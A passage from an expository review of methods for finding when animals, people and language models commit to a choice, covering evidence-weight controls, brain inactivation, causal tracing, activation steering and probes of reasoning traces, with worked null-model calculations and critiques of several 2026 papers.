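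Two further predictions held. Rats were less accurate on trials without a detected commitment, and commitments were easier to detect when the evidence was strong. Both would also be true if a "commitment" were only a large lead in the tally, so they add little support for a real commitment. A more demanding control would be to simulate neurons that follow a tally without a bound, fit the model with a bound to them, infer commitment times from clicks, spikes and choices, and plot how much clicks affect the choice before and after those times. If the drop in the simulation were much smaller than the drop in the rats, selection could not explain the rats' result.

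### When people still attend to late evidence

Balsdon, Mamassian and Wyart (2021), in *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, distinguished a settled choice from fading attention by asking people for a second judgement that late evidence could still affect. Twenty people watched about three striped patterns per second and judged which of two overlapping distributions the orientations came from. They saw 100 sequences three times each and answered as soon as they felt ready.

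The researchers then replayed the sequences at lengths they controlled. Each replay had two fewer patterns than the person's shortest viewing, the same number as their median viewing, or four more than their longest. People had to wait for a cue before answering, and then rated their confidence.

Removing two patterns made people less accurate, but the extra patterns in the long replays did not significantly improve accuracy. Accuracy might have reached its limit, so Balsdon and colleagues compared models with and without a covert bound. The model with the bound predicted held-out choices better. In the long replays, the last four patterns did not significantly improve predictions of people's choices, but they clearly improved predictions of their confidence. People were evidently still processing patterns that no longer affected their choices.

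Electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) fitted this account. Activity over the motor cortex showed signs of response preparation starting at the estimated time of commitment, which was sometimes seconds before the cue. The neural representation of evidence for the choice then weakened, while a separate representation linked to confidence continued to follow the evidence.

The length of a person's earlier viewings provides a reference point that doesn't use the choice or the brain activity on the replayed trial, but it isn't independent of the evidence. People probably stopped watching a sequence when it strongly favoured one answer, so four more patterns would seldom reverse even a perfect running tally of the evidence. Comparing models addresses this problem only to the extent that the model without a bound accurately describes a person who never commits.

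| Other explanation for a low weight after c | Control that separates it from commitment |
|---|---|
| Attention fades during the trial | Check whether late evidence still affects another judgement, such as confidence |
| Early evidence counts more | At the same time after the start, compare trials with an early c and trials with a late c |
| The lead is too large for weak evidence to overturn | Present stronger evidence after c |
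| The clicks or the choice helped to set c | Infer c without them, or run the whole procedure on a tally without a bound |

### Reading the decision as it forms

A live decoder outputs c during the trial, using only the activity up to that moment, so neither later evidence nor the final choice can affect its output. Trials on which the animal reverses its choice stay in the analysis.

Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) did this in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*. While monkeys judged moving dots, a computer continuously decoded their current preference from activity in their motor cortex and ended the dot display when the preference reached a preset value. The decoded preference predicted the choice much better than the visual stimulus did, so its fluctuations within a trial were not just noise in the recording.

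Stopping the dots doesn't test whether the choice was settled, because it removes the later evidence that might have changed it. A perfect reading of a tally without a bound would also predict the choice well when the dots stop. Peixoto and colleagues therefore used weak pulses of motion to test how the decision responded to further evidence. They found evidence for bounds whose height changes over time, with later input losing its effect once the decision reaches a bound.

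Pulses are most informative if the computer chooses their direction at random after the decoder outputs c. In the example of the rat with a lead of five and eight clicks to come, suppose the computer adds two clicks for the trailing side on a random half of the trials. Without a bound, the choice reverses on 14.5% of those trials, compared with 3.5% of the others. If the rat had committed, the extra clicks would make no difference. The researcher doesn't need to model how the clicks influenced c, because the extra ones came afterwards and the computer picked the trials at random.

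A live test still requires a decoder trained on earlier trials, usually with the animal's choices as labels. This is much less of a problem than using the choice on the trial being tested. A poor decoder may also announce c too early, while the animal is still undecided, so an effect of later pulses could refute the announced time without refuting commitment. (Changing the neural activity itself, instead of the evidence, raises separate questions about intervention.)

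### Changes of mind

A choice may still change after a correctly identified commitment time. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, in *Changes of mind in decision-making* (2009), asked people to report the direction of moving dots by moving a handle to one of two targets. The dots disappeared as soon as the hand began to move, but on some trials the hand started towards one target and then turned to the other. The researchers attributed this to a delay between seeing evidence and using it. Evidence still being processed at the time of the initial decision could then confirm or reverse it.

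This delay also affects where the evidence-weight curve should drop. If visual evidence takes 300 milliseconds to reach the tally, a commitment at 800 milliseconds can use only what appeared before 500 milliseconds, so the weight should fall 300 milliseconds before the commitment. Any weight remaining in those 300 milliseconds may come from changes of mind. The delay matters less for rats listening to clicks, and Luo and colleagues set it at 10 milliseconds in their preprint.

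Peixoto and colleagues found that strong reversals in the decoded preference were more common on difficult trials and more often went from a wrong answer to a right one, as expected from behavioural studies of changes of mind. A tally without a bound has the same two properties, because weak evidence lets it wander between the sides and the evidence tends to pull it towards the correct one. So this pattern supports the idea that the decoded reversals are real, but can't show that the monkey had committed before it changed its mind.

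A choice may stop responding to one kind of information but still respond to another. The monkeys that Kaufman and colleagues recorded often switched their plan when a barrier blocked the target they were preparing to reach. Luo and colleagues' rats might likewise have turned the other way after the inferred time if one of the side ports had suddenly closed. Their result supports the claim that further clicks no longer affected the choice, but not the broader claim that nothing could have changed it.

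## Testing the claimed point by intervention

Extra clicks and pulses of motion change the evidence. A more direct test is to keep the evidence the same and change the activity at the claimed decision point, by silencing or stimulating neurons or by altering a language model's activations as it runs. If the choice then changes, the activity probably influences it, but this doesn't show that the system decides there.

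In the random walk, pushing the tally to the right by 1, the standard deviation of its final value, reverses 68% of the trials that would have ended on the left. These are the trials whose final value would have been between −1 and 0. The timing of the push makes no difference, because a tally with neither a bound nor a leak keeps everything added to it. A researcher who pushes at the last switch will therefore reverse 68% of these choices and may conclude that the decision happens there, but pushing at any other moment would reverse just as many. A push of 3 reverses 99.7%, even at the start of the trial, before any decision has been made.

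### The design

A test that avoids this mistake has six steps.

1. Using separate data, fix the claimed point, the kind of push, its size and the outcome it should produce.
2. Apply the push at the claimed point only, then stop. Push some cases towards each option.
3. Apply the same push at placebo points, such as other brain areas, layers or moments. For claims about time, shuffle the claimed times among trials, as Luo and colleagues did.
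4. At the claimed point, apply random changes of equal size, with a new one for each case.
5. Record whether each case ends in the intended outcome, the original outcome, some other outcome or nothing usable. Keep every case in the total.
6. Repeat with earlier and later pushes and with several sizes, including zero, because some choices vary between runs anyway.

Suppose 100 cases would all end in answer B without intervention. After a push towards A, 60 end in A, 20 in B and 20 in unreadable text. After random changes of equal size, 35 end in A, 40 in B and 25 in unreadable text. The push switched 60% of the answers from B to A, only 25 percentage points more than the random changes did.

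Pushing in both directions gives another check:

targeted effect = P(A after a push towards A) − P(A after a push towards B).

If a push reduces a system to guessing between options A and B, the push has no targeted effect, because the system chooses A equally often whether it is pushed toward A or B. The system will still switch half the time, so the flip rate looks impressive.

Varying when the tally is pushed works like the test with late evidence. Once the choice is settled, a push should no longer change it. A leaky tally, by contrast, responds more to late pushes, because less of each push has time to leak away. The push must act on the tally and not on the stored choice, since changing the stored choice could reverse it long after the decision.

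| Pattern of results | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Intended switches are common before the claimed time and stop after it, on early and late trials alike | Supports the claim that the choice settles then |
| Intended switches are common at the claimed place and rare at placebo places | The place has a special role in the choice, which may still form gradually |
| Intended switches are just as common at placebo points | The activity affects the choice, but the claimed point isn't special |
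| Random changes cause as many switches | The push disrupts the system |
| Only pushes far outside the natural range work | The push may create a choice that the system had not made |
| Nothing works at the claimed point, but the method works elsewhere | The choice doesn't depend on that point alone, or the push was the wrong kind |
| Nothing works anywhere | No verdict |

### Silencing an area that predicts the choice

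In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), which processes visual motion. They measured each neuron's choice probability. Given two trials with the same stimulus but opposite choices, this is the chance of correctly telling from the neuron's firing which trial ended in which choice. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT, so LIP activity predicted choices much better.

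They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into either MT or LIP. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and caused no significant bias towards either side. Anyone who had used the decoding results to guess where the monkeys decided would have expected silencing LIP to have the larger effect.

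The controls make it unlikely that the drug simply failed to work. Electrodes confirmed that the LIP neurons had gone silent. In a separate task where monkeys chose freely between two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often. In the MT experiments, performance recovered when the stimulus moved to a part of the visual field covered by unaffected neurons, which showed that the drug had not just made the monkeys drowsy.

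Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP activity did not appear critical for these decisions. They accepted that LIP might still contribute alongside other areas that could do the same work without it. They looked for signs that other areas had taken over, within and across sessions, and found none.

### A bias that fades

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and tracked the effect trial by trial. During the first 100 trials, all four monkeys made fewer choices towards the side opposite the silenced LIP. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they chose correctly about 60% of the time when the evidence favoured that side and 80% to 100% of the time when it favoured the other. The bias had nearly disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. The bias also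 weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol.

An average over a whole session could hide such an effect. If a bias starts at 20 percentage points and falls steadily to zero by trial 500, it averages 18 points over the first 100 trials but only 3.3 points over a 1,500-trial session.

Katz and colleagues had looked for changes within sessions, so averaging may not be the main reason for their earlier null result. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections silenced only some of the relevant neurons, so neighbouring ones could compensate quickly. They also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier stimulus discouraged monkeys from accumulating evidence over time.

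It isn't clear which areas compensate. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reports scans of monkeys' brains taken while LIP was silenced on one side. When the monkeys chose a target on the affected side despite their bias, activity increased in frontal, parietal and temporal areas of both hemispheres. These increases may reflect compensation, but a scan can't show that the choices depended on them.

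The early bias does not show that monkeys decide in LIP either. Silencing LIP did not consistently reduce their sensitivity to the evidence. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the effect to a change in how likely or valuable one option seems, which would influence a decision made elsewhere. Silencing one area can also disrupt a connected area where the decision is actually made. LIP may also have more than one role. According to *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions*, Freedman and colleagues found in inactivation experiments that LIP helps to evaluate the stimulus, apart from any role in planning the movement.

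These drugs act for a whole session, so they can test a claim about where a decision is made, but not about when in a trial it is made. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* describes a faster method, in which a laser inactivated areas of mouse cortex during different parts of a trial. The researchers measured how much the evidence counted toward the choice at various times before and after the laser came on or went off, and found that the timescale of the deficits depended on the area. To test a decision point, the laser would have to switch on before the claimed time on some trials and after it on others.

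### Raising the threshold in the colliculus

A successful inactivation is more convincing if it produces a pattern of effects that general disruption would not. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* tested whether the superior colliculus applies the threshold that ends a decision. If silencing it on one side raises the evidence needed for a choice towards the other side, monkeys should make that choice less often and take longer over it. They should also become more sensitive to the direction of motion, because their decisions would rest on more evidence.

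All three effects appeared. The increase in sensitivity is the most informative, because damage rarely improves performance. Sensitivity also rose after saline injections, but significantly less. In a fitted model, the threshold rose by 31.9% after muscimol and 6.6% after saline. Response times for the affected choice rose by 0.18 seconds on average, whereas simple eye movements slowed by only 0.05 seconds. Activity in LIP also climbed higher before the monkeys responded, as expected if a later stage had become harder to trigger.

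This is good evidence that the colliculus helps to end these decisions, but not that every burst of colliculus activity is a decision point. On 10.4% of trials the colliculus produced a burst without an eye movement, and the decision continued. The paper also discusses an experiment by Jun and colleagues in which silencing the colliculus biased choices without the other signs of a higher threshold, and suggests that those monkeys may not have been using a threshold to end their decisions. To test whether a burst marks the moment of decision, researchers could trigger or suppress bursts on randomly chosen trials and check whether later evidence still affected the choice.

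### Finding a fact and editing it

In artificial networks, researchers can change any activation or weight exactly and start every run from the same state, but interpreting the results is still a problem. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this problem for stored facts, not decisions.

The locating procedure was causal tracing. A researcher gives a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and adds noise to the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer predicts "Paris". The researcher then restores the original activations one layer at a time and measures how much of the probability of "Paris" returns. The layers that restore the most probability seem to be where the model stores the fact.

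Hase and colleagues then edited facts at different layers. The strength of the tracing result at a layer barely predicted whether an edit there would succeed, and edits often worked in layers that tracing had not picked out. These findings don't invalidate tracing, which tests whether certain activations can restore a known answer. An edit only requires a place to introduce a new answer, and a network may have many such places.

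Wang and Veitch (2025) later made the placebo comparison directly in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searching for the best possible edit at each site. In their example, edits at randomly chosen sites could work as well as tuning the whole model, so a successful edit was little evidence that the site was special. Location can still affect how well an edit lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that edits to the components that look up facts held better when the wording changed, and better resisted attempts to restore the old fact, than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Researchers could similarly test a decision point by checking whether a switched choice survives rewording of the prompt.

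### Tool choices before any reasoning

Some language models can call outside tools, such as a weather service, and must choose between calling one and replying directly. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes to predict this choice from activations recorded just before the model wrote any reasoning. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. At the best layer, AUROC exceeded 0.90 for two models on two benchmarks. AUROC fell early in the reasoning but was close to 1 by the end.

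They then tried to change the choice by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations. Their vector v was the average activation in cases that ended with a tool call minus the average in cases that did not:

new activation = old activation + α·v.

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped 7% to 79% of choices, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives their results at the highest steering strength with reasoning switched on, from 100 cases in each direction.

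| Model and benchmark | Flips towards a tool call | Flips away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

As a control, they steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it flipped no choices, so the flips weren't a general reaction to any large push. This control is necessary but easy to pass, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 2,500 dimensions, a random push typically moves the activations only about 2% as far along any chosen direction as an equally large push straight along it.

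The strength of the steering is a bigger concern. According to the published formula, α = 1 would move the average no-tool activation to the tool-call average. The experiments used values from 4 to 12, or from 10 to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. At the lowest strengths, with reasoning on, steering flipped 3% to 29% of choices. A vector twelve times the natural gap could produce a choice the model had not yet made, like the push of 3 on the random walk.

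The steering also extended beyond the claimed point. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the vector from activations before the reasoning, but added it while the model processed the prompt and generated its output, so it could have influenced every step of the reasoning. To test for an early decision, one would add the vector only at the last position before the reasoning, at a natural strength, and compare the effect with that of adding the same vector at the same strength at other positions.

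### Does the probe read a decision or the prompt?

The activations before any reasoning depend only on the prompt, so the probe must be decoding something about the prompt. This doesn't show whether the model has already turned that information into a choice.

One benchmark, BFCL, combined requests that the available tools could handle with requests that they could not. Suppose that a probe recognises only whether a suitable tool is available. Half of the prompts have one, and the model calls a tool on a share r of those prompts and on a share 1 − r of the others. If we draw one case with a call and one without, the probe ranks them correctly when the first had a suitable tool and the second did not, which has probability r². They belong to the same group with probability 2r(1 − r), and such ties count as half. So

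AUROC = r² + r(1 − r) = r.

If the model chooses appropriately 95% of the time, this probe scores 0.95 without detecting any decision.

A useful baseline would be a classifier that predicts the same model's choices from the prompt's text, or from a different model's activations. If it did as well as the original probe, the probe's score would not be evidence that the model had already decided. When2Call allows a stricter comparison because it labels each prompt with the correct action. When a prompt lacks necessary information, for instance, the correct action is to ask for it, but a model may call a tool anyway. A probe that could predict which of these prompts lead to mistakes would be using more information than the type of prompt.

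Running each prompt several times would also help. All runs of a prompt have the same activations before the reasoning starts, so a probe at that point must make the same prediction for each. If the model calls a tool on 60% of runs, the probe can be right on at most 60% of them, and the choice isn't settled yet. If every run ends the same way, the model may have decided early, or the prompt may be so clear that the reasoning always reaches the same conclusion.

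Steering can't resolve this, because v contains every average difference between the two groups of prompts. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song, but with steering it set the volume to 100. The vector may have changed a decision, or it may have made the volume tool seem suitable. A better control vector would come from prompts that differ in whether a suitable tool is available but lead to the same choice.

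### Pre-committed answers and unreadable ones

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran a similar experiment on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism. They tested five models on four tasks. Probes on activations from just before the reasoning scored above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task combinations. The probes scored lowest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most of the models considerably. This counts in the probes' favor, because a model that benefits from reasoning is less likely to have its answer beforehand.

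Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering equally far along random perpendicular directions. But random steering also flipped many answers, and its effect levelled off near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. This made it a stricter baseline than the unrelated vector in the tool-choice study, which flipped nothing. The gap between the probe's direction and the random ones was widest in the larger models, mainly because random steering affected them less.

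Stronger steering also made more outputs unreadable. Cox and colleagues calculated flip rates from only the readable answers and left out settings with fewer than 20. Suppose steering leaves 30 readable answers out of 100 and flips 24 of those. The flip rate is 80% of the readable answers but only 24% of all cases. If random pushes leave 60 readable answers out of 100 and flip 30, their rates are 50% and 30%. Steering then has the higher rate among readable answers but the lower rate across all cases. Reporting both rates and the number of unreadable outputs would show whether this had happened.

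Here too the steering continued through the final answer, so it could have favoured the word "yes" or "no" directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Some of the altered reasoning contained invented facts, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, which a bias towards one word wouldn't explain. They conclude that the probes probably detect general concepts, such as "implausible", from which the answer follows. On that reading, steering changes how the model judges the question. The experiment then doesn't show whether the model had settled on an answer, and on the anachronism task, misleading reasoning text reversed more than half of each model's answers.

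### When the push does nothing

Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They could decode its answers to the anachronism questions before the reasoning began, with a score above 0.9, but steering flipped hardly any more answers than random pushes did. They suggest that such models rely more on what they write during the reasoning, though the result has at least two other possible explanations.

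An intervention may have no effect because it pushes the activations in the wrong direction. Suppose a network keeps two copies of a signal, x and y, and uses only x to choose its answer. A probe trained on y will predict the answer as well as one trained on x, but changing y will not affect the answer. This may be why Dalton could read the carries in an addition but mostly failed to change the answer by changing them.

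Alternatively, the network may have a backup. When researchers disable part of a language model, other parts sometimes take over and the output stays the same. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the "hydra effect". The LIP results are similar, but the monkeys needed hundreds of trials to compensate, while a network with fixed weights can do so within a single run. If either of two pathways is enough to produce a choice, disabling them one at a time will suggest that neither matters.

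To detect backups, researchers have to disable several pathways at once. This soon requires many tests, because ten candidate pathways form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Disabling more of the network also causes more general damage, so each combination needs its own control, in which the researcher disables an equal number of components elsewhere. The researcher must also check whether the choice changes in the predicted way or the output just becomes incoherent.

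## A worked audit of claims about when language models settle on an answer

Six studies from 2026 give six different definitions of when a language model settles on its answer. A fair audit of such a claim checks, in order, what went into the locating procedure, whether the procedure can return "none", what it would return on a null system, whether the result holds on new data, and whether it passed a test it could have failed.

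### The largest rise in confidence

Scalena and colleagues define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. Every trace has such a sentence, so evidence for a decision point has to come from what they found at and around it. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of multiple-choice science questions.

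Scalena and colleagues filtered the traces, each of which is the written reasoning from one run, before searching for boundaries. They removed traces where the model already answered correctly without reasoning, and those where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The data therefore exclude cases where the model had the correct answer from the start, and every remaining trace contains a large rise in confidence. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, 16 samples of each of the 500 problems make 8,000 traces, of which the main sharpness calculation uses 3,119. They acknowledge that their filters favour problems where reasoning helps.

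They also discarded traces where an intermediate answer differed from the final one but began with the same token (420 and 49, for example, both begin with "4"). This removed about 9% of traces overall, but 51 of the 90 from gemma-4-26B on the AIME 2025 competition problems.

The definition of confidence is unclear. The main text uses the highest probability the model gives any answer, whereas an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the main text's definition, the largest rise in confidence could occur when the model moves to a wrong intermediate guess. The appendix's definition avoids this problem, but it uses the final answer to help choose the boundary, as the last-switch rule does.

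### Is the rise sharp?

The evidence that confidence rises sharply is better than the evidence for where the rise occurs. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the evidence for sharpness is that confidence clusters near its starting and final levels, and that the largest rise is 4.6 times the second largest (median over the 3,119 traces, 95% interval 4.3 to 4.9).

The clustering is weak evidence by itself, because probabilities near 0 and 1 barely change even when the log odds change a lot. Suppose the log odds of the final answer rise from −10 to +10 in 40 equal steps. The probability is between 10% and 90% for only 22% of that rise, so most readings would cluster near 0 or 1 even though the preference never jumped.

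The ratio of 4.6 is much harder to explain this way. In the steady climb just described, the two largest rises are almost equal. Larger steps push the ratio up, because one sentence can then carry the probability most of the way from 0 to 1. If each sentence adds 4 to the log odds, the median ratio is 2.6, and if each adds 6, it is 4.4. To reach 4.6, a steady climb would have to multiply the odds of the answer by more than 400 with every sentence. Uneven steps would need less, but on the tally with occasional large steps, used earlier to calibrate the criteria sheet, fewer than 5% of trials would reach 4.6, whereas half of these traces did. The confidence therefore probably does jump in the one case for which Scalena and colleagues report the ratio, a single model on one set of problems. They did not simulate a graded process.

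A jump in confidence may have little to do with deciding, though. In a long calculation, the result may first appear in a single sentence, such as "so x = 49". Until readers reach that sentence, they still have to work out the answer themselves. A researcher could test this by giving the same unfinished reasoning to a different model. If that model's confidence jumps at the same sentence, the jump reflects what the text contains rather than a commitment by the model that wrote it.

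Dalton ran a similar test with complete reasoning. Three versions of Olmo-3, from successive stages of training, each read reasoning that the others had written about the same 77 addition problems. Accuracy depended mainly on which version had written the reasoning and hardly at all on which version read it.

### Does anything settle there?

On average, the boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for gemma-4-26B, depending on the problems, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. If the rises were exchangeable, the average would be about 50% for every model. The gemma-4-26B figures are clearly below that, but a graded process that rises quickly at first and then levels off would also have its largest rise early.

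Scalena and colleagues report that, after the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels for the rest of every trace. This result is more useful because the formula doesn't guarantee it, and a random walk would often break the pattern. It is good evidence that, without intervention, the forced answer rarely changes after the largest rise.

They also trained probes to detect from the activations whether the model had reached its final answer. They split the training and test data by question, and the probes also worked on the three other sets of problems, so the probes pass the held-out test. The probes are less successful at finding the boundary. On MATH-500, the reported detection rates were 92% for gpt-oss-20b and 98% for Qwen3-14B, but the probes fired exactly at the boundary in only 27% and 4% of traces. In the appendix, the rates for detection,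 early firing and no firing add up to about 100% for almost every setting. Detection therefore seems to include any firing after the boundary, however late, and a probe that fired only at the last sentence would score 100%. For gemma-4-26B, the main text gives a detection rate of 62% and the appendix gives 95%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The probes were still useful for stopping the reasoning early. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b answered 80% of problems correctly with its full reasoning. Stopping as soon as the probe fired kept 89% of that accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five firings in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. Cutting every trace at the same percentage of its length did worse, with accuracy falling as low as 57%. This shows that the answer becomes available at different times in different traces, and that the activations contain information about when.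 But the probe was trained on forced answers and the test also scored forced answers, so the result can't show that the model has stopped considering alternatives.

In the reasoning, sentences that open with "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. Scalena and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the later hedging is "epiphenomenal", a by-product with no effect on the answer. But we would also expect this result if nothing special happened at the boundary.

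### The corrupted numbers

To test the boundary more directly, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 by adding or subtracting between 1 and 5, then forced the model to answer. With 20% of the numbers altered, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95% when they came after it. With 50% altered, it kept the answer in 27% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 72% when they came after.

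The two conditions also differ in how much text the model was given. When the changes came before the boundary, the input stopped at the boundary, but when they came after it, the input was the whole trace, including the intact first part. The same rate of corruption therefore affected a smaller share of the input in the second condition. The table shows how much smaller, assuming the boundary falls halfway through the trace and the numbers are spread evenly.

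| Condition | Share of visible numbers altered (calculated) | Original answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of numbers before the boundary | 20% | 61% |
| 20% of numbers after the boundary | 10% | 95% |
| 50% of numbers before the boundary | 50% | 27% |
| 50% of numbers after the boundary | 25% | 72% |

The two most closely matched conditions corrupted 20% and 25% of the visible numbers, and the model kept its answer in 61% and 72% of runs, respectively. The gap is 11 points instead of 34. It still supports the boundary, since the model kept its answer more often with slightly more corruption, but the intact derivation in the first part could easily explain the difference.

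A fairer comparison would keep the whole trace in both conditions. If the text after the boundary has no effect, leaving it intact should not restore the right answer when the derivation has been corrupted. The experiment also needs a placebo boundary, such as a random later sentence at which the forced answer is already right. If comparing corruption before and after that sentence showed the same gap, the gap would not be evidence about the boundary. Neither the main text nor the appendices include such a control for this test. The cuts at fixed percentages come closest, but they belong to the early-stopping experiment.

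The last row of the table is also evidence against the claim that later reasoning has little or no effect. Altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The model may have relied on a corrupted restatement of its answer, but even then, text after the boundary can change the outcome.

### The last change of preferred action

Okcu and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each turn it reasoned and then moved left, right, up or down. They cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per turn, forced an answer at each point and recorded the probability of each action. Their last-switch rule returned a point for all 1,276 decisions.

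The median position was 0.49, and the preferred action changed 6.0 times on average before commitment. To see how much these figures can tell us, compare them with a random walk that has two options and the same average number of readings, 77. By the earlier accuracy formula, readings *k* and *k* + 1 of the walk fall on opposite sides with probability

(1/π)·arctan(1/√k).

Adding this up over the 76 gaps between readings gives 4.9 switches. The walk's other figures in the table are also calculated.

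| Figure | Two-option walk (calculated) | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Median position of the last switch | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Switches per decision | About 5 | 6.0 |
| Chance of a switch at the next reading, first tenth | About 0.16 | 0.133 |
| Chance of a switch at the next reading, last tenth | About 0.04 | 0.019 |
| Median position in the shortest and longest quarters of traces | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.32 and 0.60 |
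| Readings above 0.9 for the eventual action with a switch still to come | About 3% | 8.9% |

The median and the number of switches don't distinguish the model's preference from an unbiased random walk. The decline in switches doesn't either, because a walk gets further from zero as it goes on and becomes harder to reverse. The switch rate in the last tenth is more informative. It is only half the walk's, so the model's preference was steadier near the end than an unbiased walk would be.

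Trace length also provides evidence against an unbiased walk. The median last switch in such a walk comes halfway through, whatever its length, but the model committed earlier in short traces and later in long ones. This pattern isn't evidence of a decision, because a walk that starts on one side and takes only a few small steps will often never leave that side. Before any reasoning, the model already gave an average probability of 0.66 to moving right on turns where it eventually moved right, and it committed earliest on those turns.

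The last row concerns how far the readings can be trusted. On the walk, when the forecast for the eventual winner is p, the chance of another switch is (1 − p)/p, which is 11% at 0.9 and 1% at 0.99. The average over all readings above 0.9 is about 3%. After readings that high, the model's preference changed again about three times as often, so they overstated how settled it was.

This comparison is only illustrative, because the model had four actions. With four independent walks, one for each action, the lead would change about nine times instead of five, and the last change would usually come later. Against that benchmark, the model's 6.0 switches and median of 0.49 look steadier than chance. A proper null would need four options, the model's initial preferences and the same spacing of cuts.

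Okcu and colleagues describe the preference as stabilising gradually and do not claim that the model decides in a jump. They report that commitment nearly always came before the sentence in which the model stated its choice (99.87% of the 753 decisions with such a sentence, with a median lead of 523 tokens). This order is close to guaranteed, since a model that has just written its conclusion will rarely give a different forced answer, so only the length of the lead is informative.

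### Placebo points for the last switch

Their appendix compares each commitment sentence with a placebo, which is another sentence at a matched position in the same decision. They sorted the sentences into 12 clusters by the model's activations. One cluster contained 14.0% of the commitment sentences and 5.9% of the placebos, so position in the text can't explain the whole difference.

But a commitment sentence also differs from the matched one because it contains a change of preferred action, which fewer than 5% of all sentences do. The same cluster was also 1.64 times as common as expected at changes of action in general, including changes the model later reversed. A stricter placebo would be an earlier switch from the same decision. If the activations at the last switch looked no different from those at the five before it, they would contain no sign that it was final, just as the last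 switch in a random walk is no different from earlier ones.

They made a similar comparison for the content of the reasoning. The share of sentences that described the grid fell from 68% before commitment to 29% afterwards, while the share that worked on the solution rose from 25% to 45%. Both changes were larger than those around placebo positions taken from traces of similar length. The share that stated a conclusion rose from 1% to 12%, but no more than at the placebo positions. So the model does tend to move from reading the grid to planning around this time, and this shift could make the preference steadier without any single step settling it.

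### Can later text still change the action?

If the action is settled, further text should not change it. Okcu and colleagues took the model's unfinished reasoning and added a sentence in which the model appeared to double-check the grid and conclude that its second choice was correct. They then forced the model to answer.

| Probability of the eventual action before the sentence | Switched to the inserted action |
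|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered. The effect weakened as confidence rose, and part of that weakening remained after correcting for position in the trace.

The experiment grouped cases by confidence, not by whether they came before or after the commitment point. But more than 90% of readings above 0.9 had no later switch, so most cases in the bottom row must have come after commitment. One sentence reversed the preference in more than half of the cases in that row. Evidently, a choice that would survive ordinary reasoning can still be reversed by a direct assertion that it is wrong. However, the model had to answer immediately after the inserted sentence. If it could have continued,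 it might have checked the grid and returned to its original choice. A better test of the claimed point would insert the same sentence before and after it at equal confidence, then let the model finish.

Replacing the reasoning had a similar effect. When a grid was paired with reasoning from another turn, the model's forced answer followed the reasoning much more than the grid. The action from that other turn had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on where the reasoning was cut, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action the model had originally chosen for the grid.

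Changing the activations worked much less well. Adding a steering vector for a particular action to the activations of the last 12 tokens before the forced answer produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal size. Replacing the full activations of those tokens with activations from another decision redirected the decision in 20.8% of cases. A decoder could still estimate how decisive the model was from the activations at those tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although a baseline that used the length of the reasoning reached 0.64.

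These results don't show that the model had settled on an action or that the activations were irrelevant. Okcu and colleagues point out that nobody has found a steering direction that reliably works for this kind of choice in gpt-oss-20b, so the vector may have been the wrong one. The model could also have reconstructed its preference from the earlier reasoning, all of which it could still read.

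### A target fixed before any probe

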